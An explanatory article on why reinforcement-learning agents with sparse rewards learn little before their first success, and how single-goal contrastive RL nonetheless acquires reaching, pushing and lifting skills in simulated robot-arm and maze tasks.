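# Skills and directed exploration before the first success in simple reinforcement learning

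## Why an agent should learn nothing before its first success

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, without being shown the right decision at each point. The program acts, receives a number called a reward that measures how well things went, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, control robots and improve language models.

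Murphy (2024) sets out the field's standard vocabulary at length in *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent is the program, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent observes a state, such as the positions of a robot arm and of a block on a table, and picks an action, such as moving the hand two centimetres to the left. The environment then produces a new state and a reward. The policy is the rule that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It is usually random to some degree, so π(a | s) stands for the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. An episode is one run at the task, from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out.

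The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so discounting favours the quicker route. A value function gives the return the agent can expect from a state if it follows its current policy. Q(s, a) gives the expected return after taking action a in state s.

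Many agents learn a policy and a value function at the same time. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives their usual names. The policy is the actor, which chooses actions, and the value function is the critic, which scores them. Agents often also have a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the learning algorithm samples repeatedly, so one step can be used in many updates.

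Rewards are broadly either sparse or dense. A sparse reward is zero except when the agent completes the task. A dense reward changes with partial progress, measured for example by the distance between the block and its target position. Sparse rewards are convenient because the experimenter only has to recognise a finished task. But on the standard account, an agent with a sparse reward learns nothing useful before its first success, meaning the first training episode in which it reaches the goal by the experimenters' criterion. This holds for both main families of algorithms.

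### What a failed episode contributes

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network, directly. In REINFORCE, the simplest of them, the agent plays an episode and then changes θ by

Δθ = η Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here η is a small step size, Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move θ to make the action just taken more probable. The return multiplies this direction, so a larger return makes the action more likely next time. In a failed episode with a sparse reward, every reward is zero, so every Gₜ is zero and so is the whole update. The policy therefore stays the same no matter how many episodes fail.

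Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, prove that the true policy gradient shrinks towards zero as rewards become sparser. This gradient is the average of Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) over everything the policy might do, including the rare successes, so it can be tiny without being zero. But an agent that has not yet succeeded can estimate the gradient only from its own failures, so its estimate is exactly zero.

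The same thing happens when developers train language models on problems whose answers are marked right or wrong. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to one problem and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If all the answers fail, every score equals the average and the reward contributes nothing to the update. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the probability of this as (1 − p)ᴷ for K independent answers that each succeed with probability p. For eight answers at a 1% success rate, that is 92%.

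Q-learning, the best-known value-based method, takes another route to the same place. It stores an estimate of Q for every state and action, mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, and after each step applies the rule

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Suppose every estimate starts at zero. Until the first success the reward r is zero, the best estimate at the next state is zero and the old estimate is zero, so the new one is zero too. Lim and DeJong, in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, put it in four words, "the Q-values remain unchanged", and describe this phase as essentially a random walk.

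The first success raises the estimate for only the final action, and it takes further updates to carry that value back to earlier actions. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) shows that, in tasks without randomness where the algorithm updates all states at once, a state d steps from the goal keeps a value of zero through the first d − 1 rounds of updates and gets its correct value in round d. A replay buffer helps after the first success because the algorithm can go over that episode many times, but a buffer that holds only failures has no value to spread.

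The argument requires the zeros to be exact. A neural-network critic starts from random weights, so its first estimates are slightly wrong in arbitrary ways. An actor that trains on them will change without any information about the goal, and that can do harm. *Action Guidance* (2020), a study of agents for real-time strategy games, reports that its main agent sometimes learned no useful policy. The paper attributes this to the many updates on zero-reward episodes, which made the policy settle too early on a narrow range of actions. Its remedy was to skip the update whenever a batch contained no reward.

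The lack of any penalty for failure also matters. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons study Q-learning with values that start at zero and a reward of −1 for every action. Trying an action lowers its value below those of untried actions, so the agent favours the untried ones. In a deterministic task with n states, it reaches a goal within O(n³) steps. But a reward of −1 at every step is not sparse in the sense used here.

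### A chain of twenty choices

A simple example illustrates how long an agent can wait for its first success if it learns nothing in the meantime. The task is a chain of 20 choices, each between a right action and a wrong one. A right choice moves the agent one place along the chain, and a wrong choice returns it to the start. The only reward comes after the twentieth right choice. An attempt is one run from the start to either an error or the end of the chain.

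An agent that picks at random gets each choice right with probability 1/2, so each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. The agent needs about a million attempts on average, but half of all such agents would succeed within about 727,000, and one in twenty would still be failing after 3.1 million. Half of all attempts end at the first choice, and only one in 1,024 gets past the tenth, so nearly all of the agent's experience is of the first few places on the chain.

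Each additional choice between two actions doubles the average number of attempts needed for a first success. The average is about 1.1 billion attempts at 30 choices and about 1.1 trillion at 40. Having more actions per choice also increases the number, so with four actions, 20 choices are enough to bring the average to about 1.1 trillion.

The policy gradient on this chain is correspondingly small. If the policy has one parameter per choice (the log-odds of choosing right), the true gradient for each parameter is initially 2⁻²¹, about one in two million. Lim and DeJong ran Q-learning on a harsher version of the chain, in which even the right action sometimes sent the agent back to the start. When its estimates started at zero, Q-learning did no better than purely random exploration, especially on the longer chains.

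The chain is so hard because every wrong choice returns the agent to the start, not just because it is long. If a wrong choice moved the agent back only one place, a random walk would reach the end after 420 actions on average, instead of about 2.1 million. Random exploration does so well in some tasks partly because mistakes there set the agent back less. Liu and Brunskill (2018) study why it does well by deriving bounds for Q-learning with random exploration that depend on the structure of the task.

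Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separate the two factors in a model they can solve exactly. Their agent uses REINFORCE to learn a sequence of movements that must end on a small target. Learning time grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, and with the square of the agent's initial distance from the target once that distance is large. It does not grow with the number of time steps. But in their task only the sum of the movements determines where the agent ends up, so a later step can correct an earlier one. Errors in the chain can't be corrected, so each extra step adds a condition for success. In both cases success is rare because only a tiny share of what the agent might do earns any reward.

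### Directed and undirected exploration

The figure of a million attempts also depends on how the agent explores. If the agent could recognise each place on the chain and remember which action had sent it back from there, it would never make the same mistake twice. It would then make at most 20 errors and finish by its twenty-first attempt, without any reward before then.

The distinction between undirected and directed exploration goes back to Thrun (1992), in *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning*. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), undirected exploration picks exploratory actions at random, with no knowledge specific to exploring, while directed exploration uses the information the agent has gathered to seek out states and actions that it has visited less often or that should teach it more.

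Most practical agents use undirected exploration. The lecture notes *Efficient Exploration* list three standard methods: purely random actions, ε-greedy choice (take the action with the best estimate, except for a small fraction ε of random ones) and softmax choice (take actions with higher estimates more often). For robots, whose actions are continuous quantities, the usual equivalent is to add random noise to each movement. This noise is undirected because its distribution is the same in a state the agent has visited ten thousand times as in one it has never seen. Because the noise is independent from one step to the next, it also tends to cancel out, so the agent stays near the places its current policy would have reached anyway. Softmax and ε-greedy do use learned values, but when all the values are zero, both choose uniformly at random (provided ε-greedy breaks ties at random).

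In an early experiment, described in *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, Thrun and Moller trained a simulated robot to get past an obstacle to a goal. With random exploration, which in their words "happens by chance and is thus undirected", the robot crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 runs, and the resulting controller found no path. They then trained a second network to predict where the robot's model of its surroundings was inaccurate, and steered the robot towards those regions when it seemed safe. That version crashed in 4,000 of 15,000 runs and found both of the good routes. The reward was not sparse, because the task gave a graded score for each position, but random exploration still failed.

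Researchers usually deal with sparse rewards by giving the agent something else to learn from before the first success. They write a dense reward that gives credit for partial progress, or record expert demonstrations for the agent to imitate. They set subgoals, which are easier targets that lead up to the hard one, or add an exploration bonus, which is an extra reward for reaching states that are new or uncertain. All of this takes work, and some of it needs knowledge that the experimenter may not have. *A Single Goal Is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2025) gives the example of a chemist who wants one particular molecule and would first have to write down several easier ones. Cho and Tran point out that a badly scaled exploration bonus can also outweigh the reward for the task.

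Liu and colleagues used none of the four. They gave a simulated robot arm one observation of the finished task and no reward, and trained it with single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning, which they had expected to explore badly. Long before the agent first completed the task, it had learned to move its hand, push the object and pick it up, and its exploration looked directed.

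## How single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning works

SGCRL, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, is a form of goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which the policy takes the current state and a goal as inputs. The probability that the policy chooses action a in state s when the goal is g is written π(a | s, g). One neural network therefore produces different behaviour for different goals. A goal here is a state, such as one in which the block lies in the left-hand bin. The commanded goal is the goal that the policy receives while it collects data.

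### Two earlier methods and one change

A goal-conditioned agent can learn from a failed episode. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. A standard algorithm learns little from this except that the shot failed. But the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it shows how to hit that spot. In its simplest version, the paper's method stores each step of an episode twice, once with the commanded goal and once with the episode's final state as the goal. This is called hindsight relabelling, and the substitute goal is called an achieved goal.

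"Hindsight Experience Replay" first tested hindsight relabelling on a row of n bits, where each action flips one bit and the agent has to match a target pattern. The reward is −1 at every step until the patterns match. A neural-network version of Q-learning solved this task only up to 13 bits on its own, but up to 50 with hindsight relabelling.

Hindsight relabelling still needs a reward function, because the algorithm has to recompute each step's reward under the new goal. On the robot-arm tasks, Andrychowicz and colleagues gave a reward of −1 unless the object was within a fixed distance of its target.

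In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed the reward function. They trained a critic to recognise which states tend to follow which actions, and proved that this critic is a value function for reaching goals. This made relabelling a complete learning algorithm instead of an addition to one. Their method, contrastive RL, still required someone to supply a range of goals for the agent to pursue during data collection.

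SGCRL differs from contrastive RL only in commanding the same hard goal, s*, in every episode. This goes against the advice of Andrychowicz and colleagues, who found that their agents learned faster with many commanded goals and recommended using many even when only one matters. Other researchers have tried to automate the choice of goals, as in *Unsupervised Contrastive Goal Reaching*, where the agent proposes its own.

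| Method | Commanded goals | Reward function | Goals used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight relabelling (2017) | Many | Yes, with a distance threshold | Commanded and achieved |
| Contrastive RL (2022) | Many | None | Achieved |
| SGCRL (2025) | One | None | Achieved |

### What the agent receives and what it maximizes

The goal observation that SGCRL receives has the same format as its other observations. On the robot tasks, each observation is a list of numbers that includes the positions of the hand and the object. The agent gets no reward, no measure of distance to the goal, and no threshold for being close enough.

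To report success rates, Liu and colleagues count an episode as a success if the agent comes within a threshold distance of the goal at any step. The algorithm doesn't train on this count, so the first success affects training only by adding some states near the goal to the replay buffer.

The agent's objective is to spend as much time as possible at the goal, with earlier time counting for more. The discounted state occupancy measure makes this precise. For a policy π and a state s_f, it is

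ρ(s_f) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s_f)

where P(sₜ = s_f) is the probability that the agent is in state s_f at step t, and the sum runs over all steps from zero onwards. The factor 1 − γ makes the occupancies of all states add up to 1. SGCRL looks for the policy that maximizes ρ(s*).

With γ = 0.99, a policy that always reaches the goal at step 20 and stays there has an occupancy of 0.82 at the goal. The occupancy is 0.61 if it arrives at step 50 instead, and 0.008 if it arrives at step 20 but leaves after one step. In continuous spaces the agent never hits an exact point, so probability densities replace the probabilities.

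The occupancy measure ρ is also the distribution of the agent's state after a random number of steps t, where t follows a geometric distribution with probabilities (1 − γ)γᵗ. The algorithm gets its training examples by sampling states this way.

With discrete states, maximizing occupancy of the goal is equivalent to maximizing the return when the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Eysenbach and colleagues prove a version of this for continuous states, where the reward is proportional to the probability density of reaching the goal at the next step. The value Q(s, a, g) then equals the occupancy of g for an agent that starts in state s with action a. An algorithm can therefore estimate Q by estimating how likely each future state is, without computing the reward.

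### How the critic learns

The critic consists of two neural networks. One turns a state and an action into a vector φ(s, a), and the other turns a possible future state into a vector ψ(s_f), each with 64 entries. The critic's score is the inner product φ(s, a)ᵀψ(s_f), which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Training should make the score high when s_f is likely to follow from taking action a in state s.

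For each update, the algorithm draws 256 state-action pairs from the replay buffer. For each pair, it draws Δ from a geometric distribution and takes the state that the agent reached Δ steps later. The pair and this later state form a positive example. With γ = 0.99, Δ averages 100 steps and is 69 or less half the time, ignoring the cutoff at the end of each episode.

Each state-action pair in the batch of 256 has one true future state, and the other pairs' 255 future states serve as its negative examples. The score is an inner product of separately computed vectors, so the algorithm needs only 256 φ vectors and 256 ψ vectors to get all 65,536 scores.

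The training objective is the InfoNCE loss, which treats each pair as a multiple-choice question about which of the 256 states really came later. If f_ij is the score of pair i with future state j, the loss for pair i is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(f_ii) / Σⱼ exp(f_ij) ]

The fraction is the probability that the critic gives to the right answer, so the loss is zero if the critic is certain and correct.

A batch of three pairs with invented scores shows the calculation. In the first pair, the hand moves left, and later it is on the left of the table. In the second, the hand pushes the block, and later the block has shifted. In the third, the gripper closes on the block, and later the block is in the air. The correct answers are in bold.

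| Action taken | Hand on left | Block shifted | Block in air | Probability of right answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move hand left | **2** | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Push block | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Close gripper on block | 0 | 2 | **1** | 0.24 | 1.41 |

For the first row, the probability is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67, so the loss is −log 0.67, or about 0.41. The average loss is 0.89, slightly better than the 1.10 from a critic that scores all three states equally.

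The critic does worst on the last row, where it ranks the shifted block above the lifted one. The gradient for that row pushes φ(close gripper) in the direction

0.76 ψ(block in air) − 0.67 ψ(block shifted) − 0.09 ψ(hand on left)

This moves it towards the state that actually followed and away from the others, mostly from the one the critic wrongly scored higher. The ψ vectors move in a similar way. The critic would learn just as much if all three examples came from episodes that failed at the task. This is the main difference from the algorithms in the previous section, whose updates are zero when every episode fails.

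#### The log-sum-exp penalty

Scores learned with InfoNCE alone can be unreliable for choosing actions. The loss depends only on differences within a row, so adding 5 to every score in the last row would not change it. But an agent chooses an action by comparing the scores of different actions for the same goal, and those scores are in different rows, so an arbitrary offset in one row could give a bad action the highest score.

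The algorithm therefore adds a penalty to each row's loss:

0.01 × (log Σⱼ exp(f_ij))²

The penalty for the last row is 0.058, and adding 5 to each score in that row would raise it to 0.55. The average penalty in this batch is 0.05, which brings the total loss to 0.94. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the penalty pushes the offsets of all rows towards at least approximately the same value. An offset that all actions share does not change which action scores highest.

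#### What the trained score means

The score has an exact meaning once training has found the best possible critic. In each row, one candidate state came from the true future of (s, a), and the rest are random draws from all the future states in the buffer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate sⱼ is the true one is proportional to

ρ(sⱼ | s, a) / ρ(sⱼ)

The top of this ratio is how often sⱼ follows the pair (s, a), and the bottom is how often it appears as a future state overall. The InfoNCE loss is lowest when the critic's probabilities match the true ones. Since the critic's probabilities are proportional to exp(f), the score must be the logarithm of the ratio, up to a constant. And ρ(s_f | s, a) is the Q-value from the previous subsection, so

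φ(s, a)ᵀψ(s_f) = log Q(s, a, s_f) − log ρ(s_f)

Suppose that states with the block in the air make up 1% of all future states, but 20% of those that follow closing the gripper. The score is then log 20, or about 3.0. A score of zero means the state is as likely after this action as in general. The second term, log ρ(s_f), does not depend on the action, so for any fixed goal the action with the highest score also has the highest Q-value.

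This Q-value describes the mixture of past policies that filled the buffer, not the best possible policy or even quite the current one. The formula also doesn't give a definite value for a state missing from the data. Before the first success, s* has never appeared as a future state, so no training example directly sets ψ(s*). Instead, ψ(s*) depends on how the network generalizes from other states.

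### How the actor learns

The actor learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly, by maximizing the average of

φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g) + α H(π(· | s, g))

over states s and goals g from the replay buffer, with the action a drawn from the policy. H is the entropy of the policy, which measures how random its choice of action is, and α is a weight that the algorithm adjusts as it trains. The entropy term discourages the policy from settling on a single action too early.

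In each update, the algorithm draws a state and a goal, the policy picks an action, and the critic scores it. Actions here are continuous, such as how far to move the hand, so the algorithm can calculate how a small change in the action would change the score. It then adjusts the policy's weights to shift the action in the direction that raises the score.

"Single-goal" refers only to data collection. Every episode runs under the command s*, but the actor trains on many achieved goals from the buffer. Suppose that s* is the block in the left-hand bin, and the agent instead knocks the block against the right-hand wall. The actor can later train with "block against the right-hand wall" as its goal.

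This means the actor has never trained on s* before the first success either. When the policy is given s* as its goal, it extrapolates from what it has learned about reaching other states. Liu and colleagues also tried training the actor on s* alone, and it did worse.

The choice of achieved goals also matters. In the 2022 version, Eysenbach and colleagues compared goals that came later in the same episode as the state with goals drawn at random from the buffer. Random goals worked best, and same-episode goals did consistently poorly, perhaps because the policy then practised only easy ones. The formula in the SGCRL paper also draws the goal independently of the state.

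Eysenbach and colleagues prove that a round of these updates improves the policy, up to a small error. Their proof assumes a finite table of states and actions, a perfect critic, and a filter that discards a relabelled example if the agent would have been much more or less likely to act that way under the achieved goal than under the commanded one. They left the filter out of their main experiments because it could hurt performance, and SGCRL does not use it either. The proof gives some reason to expect the general approach to work, but it does not cover a neural-network critic trained on data that have never included the goal.

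### The complete loop

In pseudocode, the algorithm is:

```
input: one goal observation s*

fill the buffer with 10,000 transitions from random actions

repeat until training ends:

    # collect data under one commanded goal
    run an episode with actions from π(a | s, s*)
    add the episode to the buffer

    # train on many achieved goals
    for each gradient step:
        draw 256 state-action pairs (s, a) from the buffer
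        for each pair, draw Δ and take the state Δ steps later
        update φ and ψ with the InfoNCE loss and the penalty

        draw states s and achieved goals g from the buffer
        draw actions a from π(a | s, g)
        update π to raise φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g) + α × entropy

output: the policy π(a | s, s*)
```

Training starts with 10,000 transitions, or single steps of experience, collected with random actions. These amount to about 100 episodes or fewer, while the first success typically takes thousands of episodes. They give the critic initial data to train on. After that, the only randomness in the actions comes from the policy itself.

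The main settings are:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 256 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 |
| Length of φ and ψ vectors | 64 |
| Initial random transitions | 10,000 |
| Replay buffer capacity | 1,000,000 transitions |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 |
| Hidden layers in each network | 2 layers of 256 units |
| Average uses of each transition in training | 256 |

Eysenbach and colleagues used these same values for contrastive RL. SGCRL adds no setting for exploration, such as a noise size, a bonus weight or a schedule for reducing either. The networks are small by current standards, and the method takes little compute. The codebase in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (2024) cuts the training time of contrastive RL by a factor of up to 22 and can run millions of steps in minutes on one graphics processor.

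### A version with normalized vectors

Researchers use the name SGCRL for slightly different algorithms. Liu and colleagues leave φ and ψ unnormalized, so the vectors can have any length. Eysenbach and colleagues had found that normalizing them hurt performance. But *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of why the agent explores, scales every vector to length 1.

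Normalizing the vectors limits the range of the critic's scores, which would otherwise be unbounded. The inner product of two vectors of length 1 lies between −1 and 1, so exp(f) can vary by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. In a batch of 256, even the best possible scores would give the right answer a probability of just under 3%. A real future state may well be hundreds of times more likely after one action than after another, so with normalized vectors the formula log Q − log ρ can hold only roughly.

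Bastankhah and colleagues also reverse the multiple-choice question with a loss called backward InfoNCE, which trains the critic to pick out the state-action pair that led to a given future state. In the table of invented scores, this loss is calculated down the columns instead of along the rows, and its average is 0.88. Any arbitrary offset now depends on the future state and not on the action, so it cannot change which action scores highest for a given goal. For this reason, their loss has no log-sum-exp penalty.

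Both versions collect data under one commanded goal and score actions with an inner product. But the later paper's mathematical results rely partly on the vectors having a fixed length, so they may not apply to the original algorithm.

### Why its designers expected it to fail

Liu and colleagues give two reasons why they expected SGCRL to work poorly. One is that until the agent reaches s*, the critic will predict "bogus values" for it, which should be useless for training a policy. This is close to the standard argument about sparse rewards. The critic does learn from failed episodes, but only about the states in them, which do not include s*. Training the actor on achieved goals keeps the critic's values for s* out of the actor's updates, but this only partly avoids the problem, because every episode still depends on what the policy does when s* is the commanded goal.

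Their other reason is that nothing in the algorithm directs exploration. It has no bonus for new states and no estimate of uncertainty, and the entropy term only makes actions more random. Commanding a series of goals, from easy ones up to s*, should therefore have worked much better than commanding s* alone. If both reasons were right, the agent would get better at reaching states it had already visited but would have no particular tendency to go anywhere new.

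## Skills learned before the first success: robot arm and maze experiments

Liu and colleagues tested SGCRL on three simulated robot arm tasks and one simulated maze task, and it learned all four. They ran the algorithm five times on each task, using a different random seed each time. The seed determines the random numbers in a run, including the networks' starting weights, so each run in effect trains a separate agent with the same settings.

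### The four tasks

The arm is a simulated Sawyer, an industrial robot with a gripper. The policy moves the gripper in three dimensions and opens or closes it. The arm tasks come from a public benchmark that includes a dense reward for each task, but Liu and colleagues did not use those rewards.

In the bin task, the arm has to move a block from the right-hand bin to the left-hand one. The bins have solid walls, so the block has to go over the top. In the box task, the arm has to put a lid squarely on an open box. In the peg task, it has to put a peg into a narrow hole in a box.

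The maze is a two-dimensional spiral corridor. The agent is a point that moves along it, and the goal is far from the start.

On the arm tasks, an episode counts as a success if the object comes within a few centimetres of its target position at any step. For the peg, the benchmark's threshold is 7 centimetres. A block that passed through the target position and bounced out would count, so a first success doesn't necessarily mean that the agent can do the task properly.

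### Could random actions have done it?

To measure how hard the tasks are, Liu and colleagues ran a uniform random policy, which picks every action with equal probability. It had no successes in 600,000 episodes (75 million steps) on each arm task, and none in 400,000 episodes (40 million steps) in the maze.

These results limit how high the true success rate of random actions can be, though it may not be zero. If each episode succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 5 successes per million episodes on each arm task and 7.5 per million in the maze. Even at those limits, random actions would succeed no more often than in a 17-choice version of the chain described earlier.

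SGCRL had its first success within thousands of episodes. The last column below shows how many successes random actions would average in the same number of episodes if their success rate were at the upper limit.

| Task | Upper limit for random actions (per million episodes) | SGCRL's mean episodes to first success | Successes from random actions in that many episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lid on box | 5 | 3,197 | 0.016 |
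| Block into bin | 5 | 9,329 | 0.047 |
| Peg into hole | 5 | 15,895 | 0.079 |
| Spiral maze | 7.5 | 11,724 | 0.088 |

A random agent would have at most about an 8% chance of succeeding at the peg task within 15,895 episodes. But all five SGCRL agents learned the task, and their first successes took about 79,500 episodes in total. Even at the 8% upper limit, random agents would have about a 6 in 100,000 chance of succeeding five times in that many episodes.

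Luck with uniform random actions therefore can't explain the first successes, but another kind of undirected exploration might do better. Noise that kept the hand moving in one direction for many steps would probably hit the object more often than noise that mostly cancels out. Liu and colleagues did not test such noise on its own, although several competing algorithms that add randomness to a learned policy also rarely reached the goal.

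In the maze, much of the difficulty comes from the choice of goal. *Analyzing and Simplifying Contrastive RL*, a thesis that used an earlier implementation of the spiral maze, drew a random start and a random goal for each episode. Random actions then succeeded 44% of the time. The maze was 11 units wide and success meant coming within 2 units of the goal, so the agent could sometimes succeed from the other side of a wall. In 8.8% of the sampled tasks, the starting position already counted as a success. Liu and colleagues may have used different settings, but the gap between 44% and zero in 400,000 suggests that a single distant goal is far harder to reach than a typical one.

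The first success came fairly early in training. At about 125 steps per episode, it took roughly 0.4 million steps on the box task and 2 million on the peg task, out of training runs of about 15 million. Its timing was also a poor predictor of how soon an agent would become reliable. On average, the bin agents had their first success sooner than the peg agents but took longer to reach a high success rate. The paper gives only the mean for each task, so the five agents may have differed a lot.

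### The order in which skills appeared

Liu and colleagues saved checkpoints of the agents at regular intervals and watched how each checkpoint behaved. On all three arm tasks, the agents learned first to move the hand to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up and move it where it was needed. Some of these skills depend on others, since an agent must be able to reach the block before it can push it, and to close its gripper before it can lift it.

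The agents also did things the tasks don't require, which Liu and colleagues describe as "play". For example, they flipped the lid over by punching it, and pushed the block far away in a seemingly random direction. The table separates the two kinds of behaviour.

| Task | Leads towards the goal | Looks like play |
|---|---|---|
| Block into bin | Moving the hand, opening and closing the gripper, pushing the block, picking it up, placing it | Knocking the block out of the bin |
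| Lid on box | Reaching for the lid, touching it, picking it up, placing it, nudging it into position | Pushing the lid away, punching it over |
| Peg into hole | Reaching for the peg, grasping it, sliding it to the box, inserting it | Pushing the peg away, knocking it against the box |

The division is partly a matter of judgement. Knocking the peg against the box could be play or a failed attempt to insert the peg. The bin agents also learned to roll the block from one bin to the other, which doesn't fit clearly in either column. The division plays no part in training, since a flipped lid and a lifted one can both serve as achieved goals.

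The final skills in these sequences, such as inserting the peg, complete the task, so only the earlier skills could have come before the first success. Liu and colleagues report that on the bin task the earlier skills, up to and including picking up the block, did come before it. The timing is less clear on the box task, where the first success took only 3,197 episodes on average. Checkpoints on the peg task were about 3,300 episodes apart. If the box task used the same spacing, few or no checkpoints would be from before the first success.

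Hindsight relabelling can explain part of this progress, since an agent that bumps into a block by accident can learn from that how to push it. It doesn't obviously explain why the agents kept reaching new kinds of states, such as the block in the air, when they were given a goal in every episode that they had never reached. It also doesn't explain why they moved the object to fewer new positions once they could reach the goal reliably.

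Three of the four tasks use the same arm, so the experiments cover a narrow range of problems. According to Bastankhah and colleagues, later studies have found similar behaviour in locomotion and in tasks with several agents.

### One hard goal against a range of goals

Liu and colleagues expected easier goals to work better. To test this, they compared SGCRL with a version of contrastive RL that, in each episode, pursued a goal drawn at random from a set that people had chosen. The set ranged from easy goals to the same hard goal that SGCRL used. They call this version an "oracle" variant because choosing the easier goals requires knowing roughly how to do the task.

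SGCRL did considerably better on all four tasks when the researchers tested both versions on the hard goal.

The multi-goal agents pursued the hard goal in only some of their episodes, but a shortage of attempts is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The arm agents trained for about 120,000 episodes. If a third of those had been spent on the hard goal, that would be 40,000 episodes, more than twice what SGCRL needed on average for its first success on the slowest arm task.

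A fault in the multi-goal version could also have produced the gap, so Liu and colleagues repeated the maze experiment with an easy goal close to the start, which SGCRL commanded in every episode. Both versions learned at a similar rate and reached the goal every time within 500,000 steps, or about 5,000 episodes. The multi-goal version therefore works, at least in the maze, and SGCRL's advantage there depends on the goal being hard. They did not run this check on the arm tasks.

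Liu and colleagues also tested trained SGCRL agents on the goals that the multi-goal agents had used. The SGCRL agents could reach easier goals as well as the hard one, most clearly on the box and peg tasks, although they had never pursued the easier goals while collecting data. This makes sense because the actor trains on achieved goals, which include states on the way to the hard goal.

SGCRL agents thus get practice on easier goals without anyone choosing them. This could make the human-chosen goals unnecessary, but it doesn't explain why commanding them made the results worse. A plausible reason is that an agent pursuing an easy goal it has already mastered spends the episode in familiar states and collects little new data, though the comparison doesn't test this directly.

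### Different solutions to the same task

Agents with different seeds found different ways to do the bin task. One consistently pushed the block flush against the wall of its bin and flicked it into the other bin. Another usually grasped the block, lifted it and dropped it gently into place. A third used either method, depending on whether the block started near the wall.

Both methods achieve the objective because the goal observation shows where the block should end up, not how it should get there. The flicking agent succeeds without lifting the block in the gripper, although Liu and colleagues describe picking it up as a prerequisite for moving it to the left-hand bin. One agent's solution can therefore require a skill that another's doesn't use.

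Liu and colleagues suggest that this variety may arise because the agents had no human guidance. This is plausible, since the benchmark's dense reward for the bin task gives credit for raising the block while the hand is close to it, which would favour grasping over flicking. But testing the idea would require checking whether agents trained on dense rewards or demonstrations vary less, and Liu and colleagues did not make that comparison.

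### Recovering from disturbances

Late in training, the agents also learned to recover from mistakes. If an agent dropped the peg, for example, it could reach down and grasp it again.

Liu and colleagues measured this robustness on the box and peg tasks by moving the object a random distance of up to 5 centimetres along each of the three axes, or up to 8.7 centimetres in total. In one version of the test, they moved it at the start of the episode. In the other, they moved it partway through, at step 20 on the box task and step 50 on the peg task.

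The SGCRL agents coped well when the object moved at the start and somewhat less well when it moved partway through. They did better than the multi-goal agents in three of the four combinations of task and timing. Liu and colleagues suggest that SGCRL agents explore more widely, so their representations work better in unusual states.

However, the SGCRL agents were already better at these tasks without a disturbance, so they could succeed more often with one without being more robust. How much the disturbance lowered each agent's success rate would be a fairer measure. The experiment also doesn't show that wider exploration caused the difference, since the two groups differed in the data they collected and in how well they had learned the task.

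### Transfer to a new task

If the representations capture general facts about the arm and the objects around it, they should also help with other tasks. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained agents for 15 million steps to put a block in a box, then used the resulting representations as the starting point for agents learning the bin task.

These agents learned the bin task with less data than agents that started from scratch, but the paper describes the difference as "not drastic". The experiment used only three seeds, so part of the difference could be due to chance. The two tasks are also closely related, since both involve moving a block into a container. The first stage of training took about as many steps as a full run on the bin task, so the method would save data overall only if the representations were available beforehand or if several new tasks could share them.

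## How learning before success is detected and measured

An SGCRL agent's success rate stays at zero until its first success, even while it learns to reach, push and lift. An agent that learned nothing would have the same success rate, so researchers have to measure something else to find out what the agent has learned.

A success rate of zero is weak evidence of zero ability because it reduces every stage of the task to one result. Suppose an agent reaches the block in 90% of episodes, grasps it in 80% of those and lifts it after half of its grasps, but places it correctly after only one lift in 1,000. It lifts the block in 36% of episodes and completes the task in 0.036%. This agent would have no successes in 96% of 100-episode tests. By the rule of three, 100 failures out of 100 can't rule out a success rate of 3%.

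Some benchmarks report a second score for this reason. In *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025), agents must build structures out of blocks with a simulated robot arm. Success means completing the whole structure, and the second score, progress, is the fraction of blocks in the right place. The researchers tested three language models, then among the strongest available, on 27 hard tasks. The best agent completed only two of the structures and most agents completed none, but some still placed some of the blocks correctly.

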